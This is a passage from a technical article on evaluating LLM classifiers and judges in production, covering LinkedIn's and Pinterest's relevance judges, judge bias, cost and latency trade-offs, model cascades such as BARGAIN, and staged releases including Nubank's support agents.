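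A classifier's scores are often not reliable probabilities, partly because teams train classifiers on samples that contain a larger share of rare items than real data does. If the company trained on every breach report but only 1% of the other messages, a score of 50% would correspond to a real probability of about 1%. For this reason, *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra step that converts the search model's scores into usable probabilities.

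A good threshold can also stop working when the data change. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, used models that rank search results to decide whether each result was relevant. They ranked search systems by each model's verdicts and looked for the score threshold that brought this ranking closest to the one based on people's verdicts. For RankLLaMA-13B, the best threshold was about 5 on a 2022 test set and about 0 on the 2023 one. The threshold mattered much less for Rank1, which gives most results a score close to 0 or 1.

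### Finding the rare cases

A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about five breach reports, which is too few to measure recall. Precision is easier to measure, since labeling 500 of the flagged messages gives the company an estimate with a margin of error of about four points. To measure recall, the company has to find the reports that the classifier missed, which make up only one in 2,000 unflagged messages.

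The company can first check the unflagged messages that are most likely to be missed reports. Suppose 20,000 unflagged messages scored just below the threshold, and 400 of the 500 missed reports are among them. If the company labels a random 1,000 of these messages, it will find about 20 reports. Because it labelled one in 20 messages, it multiplies the 20 reports by 20 to get an estimate of 400.

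The other 965,550 unflagged messages are harder to assess. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain no breach reports, but even then, up to 0.3% of these messages, or about 2,900, could be breach reports. The classifier's recall could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 92%, even if the estimate of 400 is exactly right.

User behavior can help find a classifier's errors. *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* (Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox does this with internal data for its workplace search product. An LLM judge rates documents from 1 to 5, and people review documents that users opened despite a low rating or kept skipping despite a high one. Dropbox measures the judge's error by squaring the difference between its rating and a person's, so an error of four points counts 16 times as much as an error of one.

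These targeted reviews improve the judge, but measuring how often rare errors occur still takes many labels from ordinary traffic, so a cheap, accurate judge is useful.

### LinkedIn's judge

LinkedIn grades the results of its job and people searches with a system described by Le, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*. Each result gets a grade from 0 to 4. LinkedIn gives priority to results graded 3 or 4 and automatically suppresses those graded 0 or 1. The system has three parts:

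- **The policy** is a set of written rules for grading attributes such as job title and location.
- **The precedents** are a few hundred examples that experts on the product team have graded.
- **The judge** is an LLM that applies the policy. LinkedIn checks its grades against the precedents.

Grading each attribute separately makes errors easier to trace. In one example, a search for "Admin Assistant" in New York returned a mail-handling job. The heading listed New York, but the description required a move to Florida. The judge gave the job 0 for location, 1 for the role and 0 overall.

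LinkedIn measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa in which a disagreement of two grades counts twice as much as a disagreement of one. For people search, OpenAI's o3 began with a kappa of 0.67, and LinkedIn raised it in four steps:

| Change | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.67 |
| Corrected expert grades that the judge had disputed | 0.71 |
| Clarified the rule on people's names after experts disagreed | 0.73 |
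| Revised the grading of industries after the judge invented information | 0.75 |
| Set a standard for profiles that don't belong to a person | 0.77 |

The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.83, which is a practical ceiling for the judge. For job search, kappa was 0.76 for the judge and 0.78 for the experts.

Disagreements often showed that the policy was unclear. For example, experts graded seniority by the number of levels between the job and the one searched for, but they kept reaching different grades. They found that job seekers rule out a step down much more readily than a step up. After LinkedIn changed the rule, the experts agreed more often. LinkedIn also numbers each version of the policy, so that a drop in scores caused by a rule change isn't mistaken for a fault in the search.

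The largest gain in kappa came from changing the experts' grades. The changes were often justified, because the judge found details that people had overlooked, such as a past employer mentioned deep in a long profile, and experts confirmed the corrections. But checking only disagreements can inflate kappa, since nobody rechecks the cases where the judge and the expert made the same mistake. LinkedIn also measured progress on the same precedents it used to revise the policy, so agreement on new searches may be lower.

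#### Making the judge smaller

Using o3 to grade every candidate system would have cost too much, so LinkedIn had it grade 312,000 examples and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce its grades, a method called distillation. The smaller judge costs 1/92 as much to run and can grade tens of millions of results a day. Human graders would cost at least 154 times as much as the small judge, even at the lowest rates on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

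The small judge's kappa with experts is 0.73 for people search and 0.72 for job search. (Borisyuk and colleagues give 0.77 for the small judge, which is the figure Le and colleagues report for o3.)

LinkedIn had to stop the small judge from giving too many high grades. It added examples of grades 0 to 3 until the training set was nearly balanced, and calculated separate F1 scores for good results (grades 3 and 4) and poor ones (0 and 1). An early version for people search scored 0.86 on good results but only 0.61 on poor ones. The best version scored 0.91 and 0.85. Without separate scores, LinkedIn could have missed how weak the early judge was at identifying poor results, which it needed to do to catch bad searches.

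LinkedIn then used the small judge to train an even smaller model that helps choose live search results. The company started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, removed about 40% of its parameters, and trained it to output a single token instead of written reasoning. The resulting model can handle more than 10,000 searches a second. Its kappa with the small judge is 0.767, which measures its agreement with that judge, not with experts.

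#### What the judge caught

Before releasing a new version of its search, LinkedIn replays past searches and has the small judge grade the results. In one candidate version, LinkedIn found a 16% drop in the share of available good results that reached the top ten for searches about companies. The method also cut the time it takes to choose a candidate from two weeks to three days.

LinkedIn also grades a daily sample of live results. During one production incident, the share of poor matches in the top ten rose 40% in a week, while the closest measure of user behaviour, the ratio of jobs dismissed to jobs applied for, barely changed. Perhaps many people scroll past a poor match without dismissing it. A team watching only that ratio would have missed the problem, though one incident isn't enough to tell how often the judge would detect such problems.

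Le and colleagues also credit SAGE with a 0.25% rise in LinkedIn's daily active users. That figure is the sum of gains of 0.12% and 0.13% in two A/B tests, in which LinkedIn used the new online model to select jobs for its email alerts. The tests are good evidence that the new alerts brought more people to the site. They don't measure the value of the evaluation, because LinkedIn did not compare teams with and without the judge. The better matches also allowed LinkedIn to send more alerts, which may account for some of the rise.

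Borisyuk and colleagues report that daily active users have risen by more than 1.2% since LinkedIn launched its wider search system. This rise also came from the new search rather than from grading it.

### Pinterest's search experiments

Pinterest uses an LLM judge to measure small changes in search quality during A/B tests (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*). Pinterest trained the judge on about 2.6 million search results that people had graded from 1 to 5. Its grade matched the human grade 73.7% of the time and was within one point 91.7% of the time.

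An exact match of 73.7% is good considering that a single human rater at Pinterest is only about 70% accurate, according to *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). In that earlier study, XLM-RoBERTa matched human grades 58.8% of the time, and the much larger Llama-3-8B 60.2%. Both figures may be lower than 73.7% partly because the earlier test set had a more even mix of grades and partly because Pinterest had much less training data then.

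Pinterest chose XLM-RoBERTa because Llama took six times as long and cost six times as much to run. The smaller model can grade 150,000 results in 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Its individual grades are slightly worse, but this matters little because Pinterest averages them over thousands of searches, so errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

For each search, Pinterest grades the top 25 results and combines the grades into one score:

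score = Σ [Lₖ / log₂(1 + k)] / Σ [5 / log₂(1 + k)]

Lₖ is the grade of the result in position k, and the sums run over all 25 positions. The first result counts twice as much as the third. A page scores 1 only if every result has the top grade. nDCG, the more common version of this measure, often compares the page with the best possible ordering of the same results, so a page of equally poor results could score 1.

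The judge's page scores differed from those based on human grades by an average of 0.005 on US searches and about 0.02 on French and German ones. The judge also ranked searches less like people did in France and Germany. Kendall's τ, which measures how similar the two rankings are, was 0.65 for the US, 0.48 for France and 0.47 for Germany. For the most popular French searches, it was 0.29. Pinterest accepts the judge for measuring average changes in France and Germany, but the judge would be a poor guide to which popular French searches need work.

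#### Stratified sampling

A random sample may include too many searches on easy topics. Pinterest prevents this by dividing searches into groups, or strata, by topic and popularity, and sampling from each one. For a random sample of n searches, the variance of the average score is (W + B) / n, where W is the variance of scores within the groups and B is the variance between the groups' averages. Stratification lowers this to W / n when each group's share of the sample matches its share of all searches.

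Pinterest actually takes more searches from some groups than their share would suggest and weights the results accordingly. The last column of this table shows how the minimum detectable effect (MDE) changes, calculated from Pinterest's figures:

| Sample | Searches | Standard deviation | MDE relative to the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0.184 | 100% |
| Stratified | 2,000 | 0.096 | 52% |
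| Stratified | 5,000 | 0.061 | 21% |

Pinterest's MDE fell from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less. Most of the gain came from the lower standard deviation rather than the number of searches. Even with 2,000 searches, stratification nearly halved the MDE. Wang and colleagues considered stratification impractical with human labels because every group needs enough searches, but a company with fewer groups could still benefit from it without an LLM judge.

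The MDE covers only random error. Since no page can score above 1, a change of 0.25% is at most 0.0025, which is half the judge's average error in the US. Pinterest can still detect such a change because the judge usually makes similar errors on both versions, and these cancel when Pinterest subtracts one score from the other. The errors don't cancel if the new version favours results that the judge overrates.

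### When the judge and the product share a teacher

Pinterest still uses human labels for experiments that change its relevance ranking model. Wang and colleagues say only that this avoids potential bias, but Pinterest's earlier work suggests a possible source. The live model described in 2024 was trained on 30 million grades from a fine-tuned LLM of the same kind as the judge. If that LLM overrates certain results, the ranking model learns to rank them highly, and a judge with the same fault gives the page a high score.

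LinkedIn's system carries this risk because the 8-billion-parameter judge's grades are used both to train the search and to help decide which version to release. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for LinkedIn's job search, in which one model provided the labels for both training and the final test. In the two A/B tests of job alerts, the judge graded 29% and 51% fewer matches as poor. Some of that improvement may only show that the online model had learned to reproduce the judge's grades. The rise in daily users doesn't depend on those grades, so it doesn't have this problem.

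Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured how large this effect can be in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They took search systems from a public competition and reordered their results using an LLM judge called UMBRELA, which improved the results according to human grades. But when they also used UMBRELA to grade the reordered results, its grades ranked two systems differently from human grades in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human grades. A judge that provides good training data for a product can therefore still be unreliable for measuring the improvement.

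The bias can arise without a shared teacher. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared LLM-based rankings with an ideal order built from human grades. On one test set, the ideal order scored 0.89 and the best LLM ranking 0.75 when people were the judges. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, they scored 0.86 and 0.95. Gemini also scored rankings by models from outside its own family above the ideal order, so choosing a judge from another family may not be enough to avoid the bias.

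The bias seems to be worse when the judge is more closely related to the model it judges. Meng and colleagues found that ranking models serving as judges tended to rate their own rankings highest, followed by those of models from the same family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by larger "teacher" models, then had the teachers judge the students. In one comparison, between students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge was on average 23.6% above the mean of its win rates with the two judges. The figure fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher.

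That study tested written answers, and rewriting them in a neutral style cut the bias in the same comparison by about half. A classifier that outputs only a grade has no writing style to pass on, so the study's percentages probably don't apply to it. It can still inherit mistaken grades, such as treating a mail-handling job as office work.

A small set of human labels can correct for these mistakes if it includes results from the new version. Labels collected only on the old version's results could miss the very errors that the new one has learned to exploit. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a method that in its simplest form is:

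corrected score = judge's average on all items + (people's average − judge's average on the items people labelled)

Suppose the judge's scores for a new version average 0.80 over thousands of searches. On 100 of those searches that people also scored, the judge's average is 0.82 and people's is 0.71. Subtracting the difference of 0.11 from 0.80 gives a corrected score of 0.69. The full method gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict people's scores poorly.

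Divekar combined 100 human labels with 8,400 LLM judgments to rank three versions of a production search system. The human labels took two hours of expert time. The uncorrected LLM scores could not separate the versions, but the corrected scores ranked them in the order that an A/B test later confirmed. The best version raised daily sales by about 4%.

The number of human labels soon limits the precision, as with the support company's judge. On a public shopping benchmark, combining 30 human labels with judgments on 60,000 searches lowered the standard error only from 4.45 points to 3.50, and judgments on 3,000 searches lowered it almost as much.

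## How do cost and latency enter the evaluation?

A team can choose among options by setting limits on cost and response time, discarding every option that exceeds either limit, and deciding whether higher quality among the rest is worth the extra cost. The team therefore needs to record the cost and duration of every trial along with its grade.

### Cost per item and per correct item

The cost of an item includes the instructions, the input, any hidden reasoning, the output and all failed attempts. Vendors' price lists are a poor guide to this cost because models use different numbers of tokens for the same item. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes software for choosing a model for each request, found that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per request than GPT-5-nano, even though its input price was the same and its output price was lower.

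Reasoning can make a larger difference to cost. *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026) used four models to score Japanese companies' reports. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on cost $0.849 per company, 5.6 times the combined cost of the other three models with reasoning off. Part of that gap comes from GPT-5.5's higher price per token.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) combines cost and quality by dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate. If an attempt costs $0.002 and succeeds 90% of the time, a correct answer costs about $0.0022 on average. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and, like pass@k, that someone can recognise a wrong answer and try again. The second assumption fails for the ticket sorter, because nothing checks its labels and mislabelled tickets go into the wrong queue.

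### Choosing between options

Suppose the company tests four versions of the sorter, with these invented results:

| Option | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 tickets | Cost per 1,000 correct | p95 latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 82% | $0.10 | $0.12 | 0.6 s |
| Medium model | 81% | $0.40 | $0.49 | 0.9 s |
| Large model | 90% | $2.00 | $2.22 | 1.8 s |
| Large model with reasoning | 92% | $11.00 | $11.96 | 14 s |

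The small model beats the medium one on every measure, so the company can drop the medium one if the one-point difference in accuracy isn't due to chance. The remaining three options form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every measure. If the company had set limits of $3 per 1,000 tickets and 3 seconds at p95, it would also drop the version with reasoning.

Cost per correct ticket favours the small model, but it leaves out the harm from wrong labels. The large model costs $1.90 more per 1,000 tickets and makes 80 fewer mistakes, so each avoided mistake costs about 2.4 cents. Moving a misplaced ticket takes a minute of someone's time, which costs far more than that, so the large model is the better choice.

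Setting the limits before the test stops a team from adjusting them to suit the option it already prefers. In PyCon DE's *When LLMs Are Too Big*, two engineers from the price comparison site idealo describe sorting up to 80,000 offers a second into more than 2,000 categories. They could have met the speed requirement by adding machines, but they could not spend five or ten times as much as before. They therefore compared models by speed and quality, chose a small one, and trained it to imitate a larger one. According to the conference's machine-written summary, classification improved by 30% and costs rose by 18%.

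A limit also has to reflect what users want. Claude Code's users, for example, preferred to wait longer for better results.

### Measuring speed

Latency is the time a request takes. Suppose that of 100 requests, 90 take 2 seconds, eight take 6 seconds and two take 30 seconds. The median is 2 seconds, the p95 is 6 and the p99 is 30. The mean is 2.9 seconds, which hides the 30-second waits. In a sample of only 100, one or two slow requests determine the p99, so measuring it well takes thousands of requests.

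Slow calls matter more in systems that make many calls per run. If 1% of calls are slow and an agent makes 20 calls in a row, about 18% of its runs (1 − 0.99²⁰) will include at least one slow call, assuming the delays are independent.

For replies that appear word by word, teams measure several times:

- **Time to first token** is the wait before the model produces anything.
- **Time per output token** is the average gap between tokens after that.
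- **Time to last token** is the wait for the complete answer.

A reply of 200 tokens that starts after 0.5 seconds and continues at 0.02 seconds per token takes about 4.5 seconds. A person can start reading after half a second, and the text then arrives at 50 tokens a second, well above the typical reading speed of 6 tokens a second given in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025). Software that needs the whole answer has to wait the full 4.5 seconds. With reasoning models, the first token usually belongs to reasoning that the user doesn't see, so *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) also measures the time to the first visible token.

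Throughput is the amount of work a system completes per unit of time, such as requests or tokens per second. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) notes that increasing throughput usually worsens latency. When users are waiting for responses, a team can instead measure goodput, which counts only the requests that finish within the latency limits.

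#### Why an idle system misleads

Latency measured on an idle system doesn't include time spent in a queue. Some load tests miss this delay too, because each simulated user waits for an answer before sending another request. Suppose a server can complete 10 requests a second. With ten such users, it never has more than ten requests at once, and each takes about a second. Real users send requests without waiting for other users' requests to finish. If 12 new requests arrive every second, 120 are waiting after a minute, and the next person waits 12 seconds.

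*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) therefore recommends sending requests at a fixed rate, whether or not earlier ones have finished. The test should use realistic input and output lengths and ignore the first few minutes, when results look too good because the server's memory hasn't filled up yet.

### Live requests and batch jobs

When nobody is waiting for an answer, throughput and cost matter more than the latency of each request. Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes a system that labels hundreds of millions of anonymised Bing Chat conversations a week by topic, user expertise and satisfaction. Batch endpoints, which take many prompts at once and return the answers about a day later, cost Microsoft about half as much as ordinary calls. They also have their own usage limits, so Microsoft can use them alongside ordinary calls to increase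 throughput.

Usage limits can affect the choice of model. Microsoft's limit was 2 million tokens a minute for GPT-4o mini, compared with 80,000 for GPT-4. Response times were unpredictable, so Microsoft's software makes fewer simultaneous calls when calls slow down or fail.

Microsoft also tried putting ten conversations in one prompt, and 15–20% of the topic labels changed when it ran the same prompt again. If each conversation has one correct topic, at least one label in every changed pair is wrong, so the average error rate is at least 7.5–10%. Microsoft doesn't give the figure for conversations labelled one at a time, so batching may not be the only cause of this instability. The saving may also be small. If the instructions take 300 tokens and each conversation takes 1,000, sharing a prompt cuts the input for ten conversations by 21%, from 13,000 tokens to 10,300.

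Applying several classifiers to one conversation in a single prompt can save more, since the conversation is usually the longest part of the prompt. With the same lengths, three classifiers need 3,900 input tokens in separate prompts and 1,900 in one. Microsoft warns that this can reduce accuracy too, although Mikhailov and colleagues found little difference on average when LLM judges assessed several criteria in one call. Shortening conversations also saves tokens, but may remove the part the classifier needs. A team should treat each of these changes as a new version of the product and rerun its quality tests.

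### Caching, retries and malformed answers

Many vendors charge less for input that begins with the same text as an earlier prompt, because they can reuse the earlier computation. Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing*, put the discount at 50–90%. To benefit, a team that asks one question about many tickets should put the question first, while a team that asks many questions about one long document should put the document first.

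The team should record what share of its input tokens gets the discount. If half the tokens get a 50% discount, the input costs 25% less. A test that runs the same 200 cases repeatedly may get the discount more often than live traffic would, making the product look cheaper and faster than it is.

Retries barely change the average cost but can greatly increase the longest waits. If 3% of calls fail and the software repeats them until they succeed, it makes about 1.03 calls per item, so the cost rises about 3%. But 3% of items need at least two calls, which can double the p99 latency. Microsoft's software also waits longer after each failure before trying again, which gives an overloaded service time to recover but adds to the delay.

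Some calls succeed but return an unusable answer. Microsoft's software removes extra characters, accepts near matches such as "created" for "create", and relabels conversations that received an invalid label. A team should report how many answers were valid at first and how many needed repair. Items that still have no valid answer after the last retry should count as errors.

### Model cascades

The support company can also combine its small and large models in a cascade. The small model labels every record, and the large model relabels those where the small model's confidence is below a threshold. A cascade requires only choosing that threshold, whereas distillation, which LinkedIn used for its judge, requires training a new model.

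Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, present a method called BARGAIN for choosing that threshold. The user sets a target for how often the cascade's labels must match the large model's. BARGAIN then works as follows:

1. The small model labels every record and gives its confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its chosen label.
2. BARGAIN selects 20 possible thresholds, each of which lets the small model keep another 5% of the records.
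3. Starting with the highest threshold, it picks random records above it and has the large model label them. It continues until it has enough evidence that the two models agree often enough.
4. It moves to the next threshold down, reusing the labels it already has.
5. When it reaches a threshold that it couldn't confirm without many more labels, it stops and uses the last one that passed.

Lower thresholds send fewer records to the large model, so the lowest threshold that passes is the cheapest. *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade* (hamel.dev) suggests labelling a sample of about 500 records.

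#### The statistical guarantee

A threshold can meet the target on a sample by luck but miss it on all records. BARGAIN limits the probability of such a miss to a value δ that the user chooses. With a target of 90% and δ = 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that the cascade matches the large model on at least 90% of all records.

The test resembles a series of bets that the two models agree more often than the target T. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each record the large model labels, multiplies the stake by:

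1 + λ × (X − T)

X is 1 if the models agree and 0 if they don't, and λ is the size of the bet. A threshold passes when the stake reaches 1/δ. If the true agreement is below T, each bet loses money on average, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Because this limit covers the whole series of bets, BARGAIN can check after every label without increasing the risk of a false pass.

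With T = 0.9, the largest bet BARGAIN allows is about 0.83. Each agreement multiplies the stake by 1.083, and each disagreement cuts it to a quarter. With δ = 0.1, the stake has to reach 10, which takes 29 agreements in a row. A simpler test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the results vary, would need 116.

Testing 20 thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck. BARGAIN avoids this by testing them in order and stopping at the first failure. It can choose a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, which happens with probability at most δ.

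The guarantee holds even if the small model's confidence poorly predicts its accuracy, although the cascade then saves little. But it covers only the records BARGAIN sampled from, so a threshold chosen on last month's tickets has no guarantee for next month's.

#### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose the company has a million tickets to label. The small model costs $0.0001 per ticket and the large one $0.002, and the cascade keeps 80% of the small model's labels.

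| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 1,000,000 × $0.002 | $2,000 |
| Cascade: small model | 1,000,000 × $0.0001 | $100 |
| Cascade: large model | 200,000 × $0.002 | $400 |
| Cascade: total | | $500 |

Labelling a sample of 500 tickets to choose the threshold adds at most $1. The saving is 75%, slightly less than the share of tickets the small model keeps, because the small model also processes the tickets it passes on.

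Suppose the cascade's answers match the large model's on 95% of tickets. Tickets passed to the large model match automatically, so all 50,000 mismatches are among the 800,000 tickets that stayed with the small model. The small model's answers therefore match the large model's on 93.75% of those tickets.

If the large model is right 90% of the time, the cascade's accuracy is guaranteed only to be at least 85%. It would be 85% if the large model were right in every disagreement and 95% if the small model were. The 85% minimum is also uncertain, because the agreement has a probability δ of missing its target and the large model's accuracy is estimated from a limited number of human labels.

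This range matters because the $1,500 that the cascade saves is small compared with the cost of mistakes. If a misplaced ticket costs the company 50 cents in staff time, 3,000 extra mistakes, a fall in accuracy of only 0.3 points, would cancel the saving. The company can find out whether accuracy has fallen by having people label a sample of the tickets on which the two models disagree, because the models have the same accuracy on the rest.

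Walmart's cascade cut costs without losing accuracy. In *AutoRelAnnotator*, Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026) used three models of increasing size, each trained on 1.2 million examples, to grade how well products matched searches. Measured against human grades, the cascade was 89.1% accurate, about the same as the largest model's 88.9%, at half the computing cost. The smallest model settled 74.5% of cases and was right on 91.2% of them. For the 7.1% on which no model was confident enough, the system took a majority vote and was right 79.2% of the time.

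#### How much cascades save

Zeighami and colleagues tested BARGAIN with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on four sets of about 1,000 documents, with a target of 90% agreement. One version used a single threshold and another had a separate threshold for each label. The table shows the share of calls to the large model that each avoided, compared with an earlier method called SUPG:

| Task | SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, threshold per label |
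|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 3% | 42% | 37% |
| Court opinions | 24% | 48% | 59% |
| Film scripts | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 4% | 48% | 43% |

The abstract's "up to 86%" compares BARGAIN with SUPG, so a company shouldn't expect its bill to fall by that much. Larger datasets may save more, because the labels needed to choose a threshold make up a smaller share of the total. But a cascade saves little when the small model's confidence doesn't separate its good answers from its bad ones, as with the film scripts.

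Task Cascades, the later method by Shankar and colleagues, can also change the question and how much of the document the model processes. To decide whether a court opinion overturns a lower court's decision, for example, a small model can first check an excerpt for any mention of a lower court. Later stages can use harder questions or more of the text. An LLM agent proposes the simpler questions, a small classifier moves the most relevant passages to the front, and an algorithm adds the stages that save the most while meeting the target.

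On eight tasks, this method cost an average of 48.5% less to run than ordinary two-model cascades and 86.2% less than the large model alone. Those figures are for versions whose statistical guarantee allowed a 25% chance of missing the target. Versions without a guarantee cost an average of 36% less than ordinary cascades on a million documents, including the cost of building the cascade, with results ranging from 87% cheaper to 10% more expensive. The two-model cascades in this comparison didn't use BARGAIN, so a team can't add one paper's savings to the other's.

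Both changes are necessary. Shorter excerpts without simpler questions cost 21% more than an ordinary cascade, and simpler questions on full documents cost 55% more.

The building cost matters for smaller collections. For court opinions, it was $29.51, compared with $2.70 for an ordinary cascade. At the running costs Shankar and colleagues measured, it takes about 27,000 of the full collection's roughly 36,000 documents to recover the extra $26.81.

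A cascade can also be slower than the large model alone, because difficult records go through several models in turn. Shankar and colleagues estimated that a million documents would take 2.2 hours with Task Cascades and 0.3 hours with the large model alone, even though the large model ran on the slower of two services. The delay rarely matters for a batch job, and Walmart uses its cascade only for offline work. In a live product, the difficult requests would determine the p95 latency, so the team has to measure latency across the whole cascade.

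### When a model changes or disappears

Vendors update and retire models, and a prompt that worked with one model may not work with its successor. When a new model appears, Microsoft runs it on a small representative sample and compares the overall mix of labels with the old model's. If the mixes are similar, it runs a larger test. If they differ, it adjusts the prompt and tries again. Microsoft doesn't treat every difference as a fault, since the new model may be more accurate.

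A similar mix of labels doesn't show that the individual labels are right. If the new model moves 50 tickets from Hardware to Software and another 50 the other way, the totals stay the same despite 100 changed labels. The support company should compare the two models ticket by ticket and have people check the tickets whose labels changed. It also needs to measure cost, latency and malformed answers again, because the new model may use more tokens or follow the required format less reliably. If it does this before the old model's retirement date, it can still run both models on the same tickets.

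A cascade needs a new threshold when either model changes. A new small model may produce different confidence scores, so a threshold of 0.9 may no longer keep the same kinds of records. A new large model changes the labels the cascade is supposed to match, so the company has to label a fresh sample with the new model and measure that model's accuracy again. A price change doesn't affect the agreement, but it can eliminate the savings. The cascade saves money only if the share of records the small model keeps is greater than the ratio of its price to the large model's, which is 5% in the worked example.

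Cascades can also lose accuracy even when the models stay the same. Rokon and colleagues recalibrate Walmart's confidence scores every quarter, using 50,000 recent examples, because outdated scores send records to the wrong model without any visible error. They found that small changes to the input format reduced accuracy by 10–15%, so a team should run the same tests after changing the code that prepares the input.

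## What can be learned only after release?

Only a release shows how people respond to a change and whether it works with the live product's servers, databases and messages. Teams usually release in stages so that the first faults affect few users.

### Running the new version silently

Suppose the support company switches its reply system to a new model, and the new version passes the stored tests. The company can first run it in shadow mode, where both versions receive every live message but customers see only the old version's replies. The software company Bizzi, in *ADLC Stage 3, Testing (Shadow + A/B)*, recommends measuring how often the versions agree, comparing their response times and costs, and checking whether the new one is less safe.

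Shadow mode can reveal crashes, slow responses and malformed answers without risk to customers. A day is often enough to find common faults, while a full week covers weekday and weekend messages. tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026) notes that running two models roughly doubles the bill, and advises saving shadow mode for major changes. A cheaper first step is to replay last week's messages through the new version and have an LLM judge compare the replies.

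Shadow mode can't show how customers would react to the new replies, which is a particular problem in longer conversations. If only the new version asks for an order number, the customer never sees the question, and the rest of the conversation no longer fits what the new version said. The new version also can't take real actions, because both versions might send a technician to the same customer. The company has to give it simulated tools instead, so the real ones aren't tested.

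### Releasing to a small share of traffic

The next stage is a canary release, which Microsoft's teams also use. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes one that sends about 10% of traffic to the new version. Software scores both versions continuously and restores the old one if the new one does worse.

A canary release can reveal serious faults within hours or days, but it is slow to detect small changes. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to a new version. A fault that affects one conversation in 50 has an 87% chance of occurring at least once on the first day (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), although someone still has to notice it. But if the new version raises the share of conversations passed to staff from 20% to 22%, the company would need about 33 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If it split traffic evenly between the versions, it would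 need less than two days.

Bizzi says it caught most of its production regressions through shadow mode or a gradual release rather than evaluation, but it gives no figures. The comparison also understates the value of its offline tests, because any fault they caught would never have reached production.

### Measuring the effect with an A/B test

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version over the same period, so a holiday or an outage affects both groups. The company should assign customers, not individual messages, so nobody switches versions mid-conversation. It should also choose its main measure in advance. *CARE* (2026), which describes a way to improve customer-service agents, uses satisfaction as the main measure and treats transfers to staff as secondary, because a transfer is sometimes the right outcome.

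A/B tests usually last days or weeks (freeCodeCamp gives 14 to 30 days as typical), so they miss slower effects. freeCodeCamp gives the example of Airbnb, which couldn't tell whether a rise in bookings during a test meant people were booking more or just booking earlier.

A test of a whole system also can't show which part caused the result. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an eight-day A/B test of a support agent's documents, tools, harness and model together, followed by about five weeks of monitoring. According to the paper, these results don't establish how well the agent would handle later changes in customers' requests or the product's rules.

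#### Nubank's support agents

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million users, builds support agents on models that other companies train. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes one that answers questions about card deliveries. Nubank tested ten versions of it on customers, starting each at 1% of traffic.

It used two main measures. The self-service rate is the share of conversations that customers complete without asking for a person. The transactional net promoter score (tNPS), taken from a survey after the conversation, is the percentage of people who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

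The agent raised the self-service rate by 29 points and tNPS by 37 points. The starting version could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff, while later versions could track deliveries and reissue cards. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the new tools.

Versions of Nubank's agent with fewer failures in offline tests also had higher satisfaction in production. This doesn't fully support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that offline improvements reliably predict live ones. Nubank discarded candidates that scored poorly offline, so it never learned how they would have done with customers. The agent also gained new tools across these versions, which could have improved both offline and production results.

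Nubank later added a test with simulated customers, described in *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026). A language model plays the customer and responds to what the agent says, which avoids shadow mode's problem with conversations. The simulator also makes up the results of tool calls, so the test doesn't cover the bank's own systems.

The simulated and live scores had a correlation of 0.74 across four versions. With so few versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Only 22% of them used 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers.

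The simulation still helped Nubank narrow its choices. Nubank tested 29 model configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to replace GPT-5.2. Qwen had failed a check on retrieving status information in 35% of the conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, so Nubank revised the prompt before testing the model with customers. In the A/B test, the self-service rate rose by 8.8 points and p95 latency fell by 25%. Customer satisfaction, measured by tNPS, changed by −1.2 points, with an interval from −4.0 to 1.6, so it may have fallen by as much as four points, stayed the same or risen slightly.

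### Feedback from users

Each kind of feedback can mislead in its own way:

| Signal | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
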